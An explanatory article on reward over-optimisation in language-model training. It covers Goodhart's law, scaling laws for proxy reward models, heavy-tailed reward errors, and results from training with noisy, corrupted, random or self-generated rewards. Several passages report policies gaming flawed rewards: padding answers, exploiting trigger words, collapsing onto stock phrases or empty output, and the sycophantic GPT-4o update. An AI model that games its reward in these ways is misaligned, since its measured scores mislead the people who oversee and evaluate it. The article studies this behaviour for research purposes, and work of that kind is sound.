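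An imperfect measure does not necessarily cause true quality to decline. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional as players than they are in height. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both following bell curves with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average true reward is

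s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, the fraction is 3/4. An answer that scores 2 has a true reward of 1.5 on average, and one that scores 4 has a true reward of 3. The proxy overstates every gain, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, however hard the policy optimises.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the policy outside the range in which the proxy was accurate. In Gao and colleagues' example, the reward model has learned to favour length, so the policy keeps making its answers longer after extra words have stopped helping. *Embedded Agency* compares error from noise to interpolation error, and error from leaving the range to extrapolation error.

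Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy also includes causal Goodhart, in which the proxy rewards a by-product of quality. For example, lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative, even though informative answers tend to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used weren't capable of this.

The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so regressional Goodhart with bell-curve noise can't be the full explanation. They link the α term in their laws to regressional Goodhart, but attribute the decline and the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, which they describe as an out-of-distribution failure of the reward model. This interpretation fits the curves and explains why β shrinks as the proxy reward model gets larger. They didn't test it directly, for example by checking whether the answers that lowered the gold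 score were unlike the training data.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a formula for the true gain of an ideal policy trained on a proxy. With λ for the KL coefficient, it is

true gain = Cov( r_true, e^(r_proxy/λ) / Z )

The covariance is over answers from the reference model, and Z is the average of e^(r_proxy/λ). The true reward rises as long as the answers that gain the most probability tend to be good. Because a small λ amplifies differences in score, a rare answer with a mistakenly high score can gain enormous weight.

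A hypothetical reference model with three kinds of answer shows the effect. Ordinary answers make up 89.9% of its output and have a true reward of 0. Good answers make up 10% and have a true reward of 1. The proxy scores both kinds exactly right. The remaining 0.1% are bad answers with a true reward of −1, and the proxy gives them 2. The ideal policy for each λ is:

| λ | KL (nats) | Share of bad answers | Proxy reward | True reward |
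|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 1.4 | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 4.2 | 58% | 1.56 | −0.19 |

Although this proxy is exact on 99.9% of the reference model's answers, the true reward rises, peaks and then drops below its starting value. The first half of the improvement is real, but the proxy reward does not show when the true reward starts to fall.

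### When a KL limit gives no protection

In the example above, the policy had to move more than a nat before the bad answers did serious harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that almost no movement is needed if the proxy's errors are extreme enough.

The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. If that chance is 1/t³, errors above 1,000 occur in one answer in a billion. A policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL from the reference model of only about 0.15 nats. A policy that gives an answer with an error above a million once in every 100,000 attempts gains as much with a KL of 0.0003 nats. Its other answers are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed.

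The proof generalises this calculation. For any heavy-tailed proxy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL. This does not hold for a light tail. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), each of the two policies above would need a KL of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty enough makes the policy's average true quality arbitrarily high.

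*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in a similar model. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails, and the scores mostly looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The highest score they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary text, but the chat model would almost never write that sequence. Making it do so 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02.

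This failure can't happen with a bounded reward, because no error can be larger than the range of the scores. A *Math-Shepherd* reward model outputs a probability, so DeepSeekMath's reward model probably avoided this failure. GRPO adds a second limit, since an answer's advantage in a group of 64 stays below 8 however extreme its score is.

Light-tailed errors are harmless when they are independent of quality, so if real reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw needs explaining. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality. The features that earn an undeserved high score, such as padding or false confidence, may also make the answer worse. This is close to the extremal account and to the three-answer example, in which the overrated answers are also the worst. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge other possibilities, including that OpenAI's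 reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

### A problem of measurement or of generalisation?

Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to how the reward model generalises from its training data to new answers. Lambert attributes it to the metric instead, and contrasts it with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, Lambert argues, the policy improves at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but "the metric itself was never quite right". The slides for Lambert's *Lecture 9* describe this as a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem.

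Part of the disagreement is about whether "generalise" refers to the policy or the reward model. A policy can generalise well, in the sense of earning high scores on new prompts, because the reward model generalises badly and overrates the same kind of answer everywhere. But the two diagnoses also lead to different predictions.

If the metric is wrong, the labels themselves are a poor measure of quality. A second reward model trained on other labels from the same people would have the same fault, so the two would keep agreeing while real users became less satisfied. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. If the fault is generalisation, two such reward models should agree on familiar answers and disagree more as the policy moves away from them. More data and larger reward models should postpone the decline, and the people who supplied the labels would notice the decline if asked to judge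 the new answers.

The controlled evidence favours poor generalisation over flawed labels as the explanation. In the Gao experiments, the labels were correct by definition, and more data and larger proxy reward models helped. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. Both halves came from the same source, so a flaw in that source's preferences would have affected both reward models alike.

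Lambert's diagnosis fits a failure at OpenAI better. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that validated almost anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. The training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Test users preferred the new version, although some expert testers said it felt off. The people whose ratings were used liked the result, at least at first, so even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have given it high scores.

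Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves out this second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. Total over-optimisation is the sum of both gaps. The DeepSeekMath conjecture concerns only the reward model's failure on unfamiliar inputs.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. The researchers trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

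Win rates rose with KL and then fell. Under the looser constraints, the policies often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so these data support a rise and fall in win rate but don't favour either formula.

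Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many different policies can fit the preference data equally well. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers that were compared. Suppose the data contain two answers, each preferred once over the other. The loss is lowest when both have equal probability. A policy that gives each answer half the time achieves this, but so does one that gives neither and always produces a third answer that nobody has judged. In a small simulated problem, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. Training on summaries made even the preferred answers less likely.

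This failure occurs even without a search for high scores. A finite set of comparisons leaves most possible answers unjudged, and training can shift the policy towards those answers whether or not a separate network supplies the reward.

### How far more preference data can help

If the decline comes from poor generalisation, more comparisons should allow more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much. In their model, the average gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats is at most

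σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the chance that any particular response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. When p is higher, comparisons made for one prompt are more often useful for others.

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it starts with a base policy that chooses responses without knowing their rewards. An inequality from information theory shows that a policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

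A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for the current prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so on average those are no better than a random pick. At best, the policy chooses the top response among the 2pM candidates, and its average lead over the mean is at most σ√(2 log N) with N = 2pM, the same form of limit as for the top score in best-of-n.

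The logarithm makes extra data disappointing. With p = 0.001 and no effective limit on KL:

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | KL at which the data become the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3.6σ | 6.4 nats |
| 3 million | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats |

Ten times the data raises the ceiling by about 17%. It also raises the KL that the data can support by 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means choosing from about 16,000 samples instead of 1,600. If developers limit the policy to 2 nats of KL, the ceiling is 2σ with either amount of data.

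The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve, so comparing two responses gives no information about a similar third one. Real reward models are built to make that inference, which only p represents here. The model also assumes that the people collecting comparisons choose the pairs in advance, without looking for the most informative ones. A suitable dataset and proxy can provably come within a constant factor of the ceiling, so the square root of the logarithm isn't just the result of a loose proof.

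The bound levels off but never falls. In the proof, the best proxy gives every response its expected true reward given the data, so a response that nobody compared gets the average reward. Optimising against this proxy can't lower expected quality. A real reward model gives unfamiliar responses confident scores, high or low, and true quality declines because of the high ones.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then let each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For every amount of data they recorded the highest gold score at any n. They fitted these peaks with a + b·f(M), trying four functions f. For the smallest proxy, the share of variance explained was:

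| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically. It is weaker evidence for the square root, because for this proxy the researchers couldn't statistically separate √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The constants a and b were free, so the fit doesn't test the bound's height or any value of p.

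Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt and increased M by adding prompts, from 2 in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The curve therefore also shows how much a wider range of training questions improves a proxy's choices on unfamiliar ones, and most of the improvement comes from the first prompts added. The researchers only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so whether the same law holds when training changes the policy remains untested.

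### A gold score is not a test of competence

Despite its name, Gao's gold model estimated which responses contractors would prefer and did not check them against correct answers. A policy can raise its gold score by being more polite, more detailed or better organised without becoming able to solve any new problems.

An example in Gao and colleagues' appendix shows that the gold model, which the experiment treats as the true reward, can score a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters picks the best of n answers. With ten samples it picks "A sponge", the right answer, which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 it picks a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 it picks an answer about a pothole, a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages vehicles,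 which has a gold score of 0.55.

Raychev and colleagues report a subtler case. In one of their highest-rated settings, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint shared the same opening line. The gold model compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a policy for telling the same story every time. The researchers also had another language model compare the best stories from policies trained with judges that reasoned first and policies trained with judges that didn't. The gold model had rated the second group higher, but the other model chose that group's stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm the ranking.

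The over-optimisation laws therefore describe how highly a particular network scores a policy's answers. The rising part of the curve could reflect pure sharpening, new ability, or better presentation. The falling part contradicts the milder half of the DeepSeekMath conjecture, that a reward model which generalises badly would merely stabilise the policy, because enough optimisation against such a reward model can leave the policy worse than it started.

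Correctness can fall in the same way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal reasoning with GRPO and checked its answers on 84 held-out questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007, so a small divergence did not guarantee that accuracy would hold. On a larger set of 320 questions, the final model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy measured on one answer per question can't show whether the model had lost the ability to answer those 141 questions or had only become less likely to use it.

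## Can a model still improve when its rewards are noisy, wrong or random?

Some language models improve a great deal under rewards that are wrong almost half the time, and a few have improved even when rewards were assigned at random. However, heavy optimisation against a flawed reward model can leave a language model worse than it was before training. The outcome depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the language model can learn, and on what it could already do before training.

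### How random errors weaken the signal

Take a checker that gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it fails to reward. A correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The gap between the two is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect checker, −1 for one that is always wrong, and 0 for a coin toss or a checker that accepts everything.

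Suppose the errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. The average reward for an answer y is then FPR + J × c(y), where c(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, FPR is the chance that a wrong answer is rewarded, and J is the chance that a correct answer is rewarded minus FPR. Training subtracts the average reward, so FPR cancels, and the average update is J times what it would be with perfect rewards. If J is positive, the policy still improves, but more slowly. If J is zero, the policy drifts randomly, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

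GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which the errors change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect in a simplified model of training. If p is the chance that the policy gives a wrong answer, and η is the learning rate, then

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether p rises or falls. When J is positive, p eventually falls to zero, and noise affects only how long that takes.

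The delay can be long, though. Suppose the checker mislabels 25% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, so J is 0.5. By this formula, a policy that is right half the time learns half as fast as it would with perfect rewards. At 90% accuracy it learns a third as fast, and at 99% a ninth as fast. The slowdown grows with accuracy because perfect rewards would barely vary by then, which makes GRPO magnify the few remaining mistakes. Random errors keep the rewards varied and remove that boost.

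A KL penalty makes the damage from noisy rewards permanent, because training settles where the penalty balances the reward. Rad and colleagues show that with a strong penalty, the final gain is roughly proportional to J, the checker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A noisier checker therefore produces a worse policy however long training runs.

In their analysis, when J is positive, the correct method that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other correct methods. A model can therefore reach high final accuracy while producing a narrower range of solutions.

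### Tests with deliberately corrupted rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, to write Python programs. They used about 10,000 problems, GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Unit tests judged each program, and the researchers then flipped some of the verdicts at random. These are the accuracies on new problems after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs:

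| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. The fall to 0.2% is surprisingly large for a J of −0.1, and Rad and colleagues suspect that a limit on answer length caused part of it. A deteriorating policy may write longer answers, and the software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the limit, even correct ones, which would have lowered J further.

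In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula explains why this happens when the policy is usually wrong. A checker that misses 70% of correct programs but never rewards a wrong one gives rare but reliable rewards, which GRPO magnifies. If the checker instead rewards 70% of wrong programs, most of its rewards go to wrong programs. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula predicts an initial push more than twice as strong with the first checker as with the second.

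None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one, but the experiment was too short to show whether they eventually would have. It therefore supports the claim about direction better than the claim that noise only causes delay.

The result in mathematics was more dramatic. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems. They reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9% with clean rewards and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. Training failed only when rewards were reversed on 50% of them.

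Reversing a share f of the rewards gives J = 1 − 2f, so reversing 40% leaves J at 0.2. Training rewarded the policy for wrong answers on the reversed questions, but correctly rewarded questions outnumbered them by three to two, and all the questions updated the same network weights.

Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, did worse than J predicts. With rewards reversed on 30% of the questions, J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability before training. The theory assumes that a model answers correctly often enough for the average signal to emerge from the noise, and a weak model may not.

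The effect of wrong rewards also depends on whether they fall on individual answers or on all the answers to a question. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected flipping individual answers to slow training without much effect on the final result. But in a later experiment, described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping those of up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

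### Rewarding the sound of reasoning

Lv and colleagues suspected that rewarding a wrong answer does little harm because the reasoning before it may still be good. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B without checking its answers, giving it a small reward for each of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", and a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, close to the result with clean rewards. It then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it hit the length limit without giving a final answer.

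The researchers call this direct evidence that the model needed little new knowledge. But they chose the phrases from the outputs of a model they had already trained on correct rewards, so the policy did get some information about what works. The starting score of 5% is also suspiciously low. Other researchers have found that the Qwen base models score far worse on questions in an unfamiliar chat format, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

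In a third experiment, Lv and colleagues trained policies with real reward models, which they had trained on human ratings of helpfulness to 65%, 75% and 85% accuracy. GPT-4o compared the policies on 200 questions. The policy from the 85% model beat the one from the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one from the 65% model by a net 25%. The 65% model's scores also had about a third of the variance of the 85% model's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of variance.

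### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The theory behind J assumes that the error rates stay the same whatever the policy does, but they change if the policy learns to produce a feature that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a policy solves 30% of problems, and 1% of its answers contain an irrelevant feature that the checker always rewards. The false positive rate is 1% and J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.99, so the checker looks excellent. But answers with the feature earn 1, while other answers earn 0.3 on average, so training makes the feature more common. Once every answer has it, the false positive rate is 100% and J is 0. Correct answers then earn no more than wrong ones, so the reward no longer keeps accuracy from falling.

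Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced errors of this kind into simple arithmetic tasks. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker rewarded any answer containing a particular word, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi. With a second trigger, accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. A third trigger was rewarded only half the time, and the policy never exploited it.

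The damage depended on how much more reward the trigger earned than other answers, multiplied by how often the policy initially produced it. A trigger that works half the time gives little advantage to a policy that can earn as much reward by solving the problem, and training can't reinforce a trigger that the policy never produces. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts the outcome, though they note that real checkers may have several interacting faults, unlike the single planted faults in their experiments.

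Policies have found similar errors in real checkers without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the same stock phrase. In another set of experiments with a judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If an 81% accurate judge made random errors, J would be about 0.6, three times its value in Lv's run with 40% of questions reversed, so the pattern of a judge's errors evidently matters more than their number.

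A policy can't exploit every systematic error in its reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose unit tests passed some incorrect programs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs. Even so, accuracy on new problems barely suffered, and the share of false positives didn't grow in any of the three model families tested. Gaps in the unit tests presumably differ from task to task, so no single habit would let a policy exploit them all.

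A reward model that becomes erratic on unfamiliar inputs may therefore still be usable, while one that consistently overrates a certain kind of answer may not be.

### Improvement from a coin toss

With random rewards, J is exactly zero and the policy should only drift, which is roughly what happened in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment. But Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that Llama and OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5's release.

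*Spurious Rewards* attributed the gains to clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Likely tokens can therefore gain more probability in one update, so random rewards might strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing out code, which happens to help it in mathematics.

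In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper bound on the effect of clipping and found the effect too small to serve as a learning signal. They show that clipping makes a policy more confident, but confidence alone doesn't make it more accurate.

### Had the model memorised the test?

MATH problems and their solutions were on the internet for years before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether the models remembered them. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. The table shows how often it reproduced the rest of the problem word for word, and how often it went on to state the right answer to a question it hadn't fully seen:

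| Model | Benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5, so the model can't have seen it. The contrast leaves little doubt that Qwen2.5-Math had seen many MATH-500 problems.

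Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance beyond their estimate of the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from memorisation. They argue that if mathematical strength were the cause, random rewards should have helped on the new problems too.

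That argument isn't conclusive, because the new problems aren't just newer than those in MATH-500 but also different in kind. They are long numerical expressions with decimal answers, and a habit that helps with word problems may not help with them.

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues offer another explanation for part of the gain. Researchers had measured Qwen's starting accuracy using a chat format that the base model had never been trained on. Without that format, the base model scored much higher, and the apparent gains from reinforcement learning largely brought it back to that higher score.

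In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside the network. They tracked perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. As Qwen2.5-Math trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the questions. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They also found a group of middle layers that seem to trigger recall, and could raise or lower performance on memorised benchmarks by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

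They partly assumed their conclusion by classifying a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Training could also have corrected an answer by improving its format. On LiveMathBench, where memory can't help, they saw small gains, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that these gains came from better-structured solutions.

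### Was the model simply strong enough?

Chen and colleagues dispute that memorisation fully explains the gains from random rewards, since they report such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as well as in Qwen-Math. They propose instead that bad rewards harm strong models less. When seven of a model's eight answers are right, random rewards can reinforce at most one wrong answer, compared with up to seven when only one is right.

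This explains why random rewards might do little harm to a strong model, but it is less clear why they would help. The experimental results also conflict, since other researchers saw little or no gain in Llama. Gupta and Joshi note that the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, and consider the question open.

In September 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model being trained from the answers it was trained on. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, saved at different stages of its original training. The earlier came from the end of general pre-training, and the later had seen another five billion tokens of more selective data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers attached random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with exactly the same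 answers and rewards, 16 times each:

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this, because both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward. Memorised answers can't account for it either, since the problems were newly generated.

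The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, one of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run supplied nearly all of the mean gain of 4.5 points, and the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Results also varied greatly between neighbouring checkpoints. Over twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. Training on random rewards looks like a random walk that occasionally reaches a much better policy, and a researcher needs the correct answers to know which run to keep.

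Another experiment hints at what the lucky runs learn. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with meaningless strings of tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and ended at 68.5% in the best run with random rewards. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from questions that contained none. It seems to have become better at responding to the instruction with the step-by-step answers it could already write. Mao and colleagues accept that it may only have become better at choosing among likely answers.

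No single explanation covers all these results. Memorisation is well supported for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, and the chat format explains some of the same gain. Neither explanation applies to OLMo on synthetic arithmetic, where the gain most likely comes from a skill the model already had but used unreliably. The case that clipping directly causes the gains is the weakest.

### A model that rewards itself

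Unlike random rewards, rewards based on a model's own evaluation of its answers contain some information about correctness, but only information the model already has. A common example is the majority-vote reward that He and colleagues analysed, which trains the policy to give its most common answer even more often.

If the most common answer is right, every reward is correct and J is 1, but if that answer is wrong, correct answers get no reward and J is negative.

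J can be negative even when most rewards are correct. *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained models in this way, and Gupta and Joshi report that at the start only 37% of the majority answers were right but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model answers a hard question 64 times. The most common answer is wrong and appears five times, the right answer appears twice, and the other 57 are all different wrong answers. The five are wrongly rewarded and the two right answers get nothing, but the other 57 correctly get nothing. So 89% of the rewards are right, although J is −0.08 and the only answer that training reinforces is wrong.

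Early gains can still be large. *TTRL* raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Some of that gain may come from memorization. Wu and colleagues found that, given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could complete the rest word for word for 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none of the AIME 2025 problems.

Longer training on larger sets of questions tends to fail. Gupta and Joshi cite He and colleagues' finding that every reward of this kind that they studied, including rewards for the model's own confidence, eventually led to collapse, by around 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Once a policy gives the same answer every time it attempts a question, it earns the full reward whether or not that answer is right. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study,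 accuracy during training fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

Average accuracy can hide the early stages of this. In one study, across three models, training on majority votes made 21.6% of problems unsolvable in practice and only 0.7% newly solvable, yet accuracy with one answer per question stayed level or rose. This resembles the DeepSeekMath conjecture that training makes the output distribution steadier without adding ability, except that these models also lost some ability.

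### What a gain under a bad reward reveals

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so when a policy improves under them, the improvement must come from what the model had already learned, brought out by the prompts and the updates. Its earlier score therefore understated what it could do or remember. OLMo-2's earlier checkpoint scored only 2.5% on arithmetic, but 500 steps with correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. The model already had most of what it needed, but at that stage it took accurate rewards to bring it out.

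A rise in benchmark accuracy is poor evidence that a reward model judges well. A better test is to train the same model several times with the reward model and several times with random rewards, then compare the results on problems written after the model was trained. Few studies do all of this. The evidence on noisy rewards also relies heavily on Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy.

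DeepSeekMath's five-point gain on MATH had no such control. But its policy had already been instruction-tuned, which should have left less to gain from learning a format. When Wu and colleagues gave spurious rewards to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it gained very little.

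## What do repeated sampling and majority voting reveal about ability?

Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeekMath's maj@k but not its pass@k, and Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's fundamental capabilities had not improved. That inference uses pass@k, which is how often at least one of k samples ends in the right answer, as a measure of capability. Pass@k can differ from ability in several ways, and researchers disagree about what "ability" should mean.

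### Estimating pass@k

Drawing only k samples per problem and checking whether any is correct gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. Their estimate, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one of the c correct ones.

Suppose 2 of 200 samples are correct and k is 100. A random half of the samples misses both correct ones about a quarter of the time, so the estimate of pass@k is 75%. Plugging the observed success rate of 1% into 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ gives only 63%, and this method gives estimates that are too low on average. The curve of pass@k against the success rate flattens as it rises, so overestimating the rate raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

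### A model that gets better and worse at once

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, a model solves one with probability 0.40 and the other with probability 0.05. Training raises the first to 0.90 and lowers the second to 0.

| Samples (k) | Pass@k before | Pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 50.0% |
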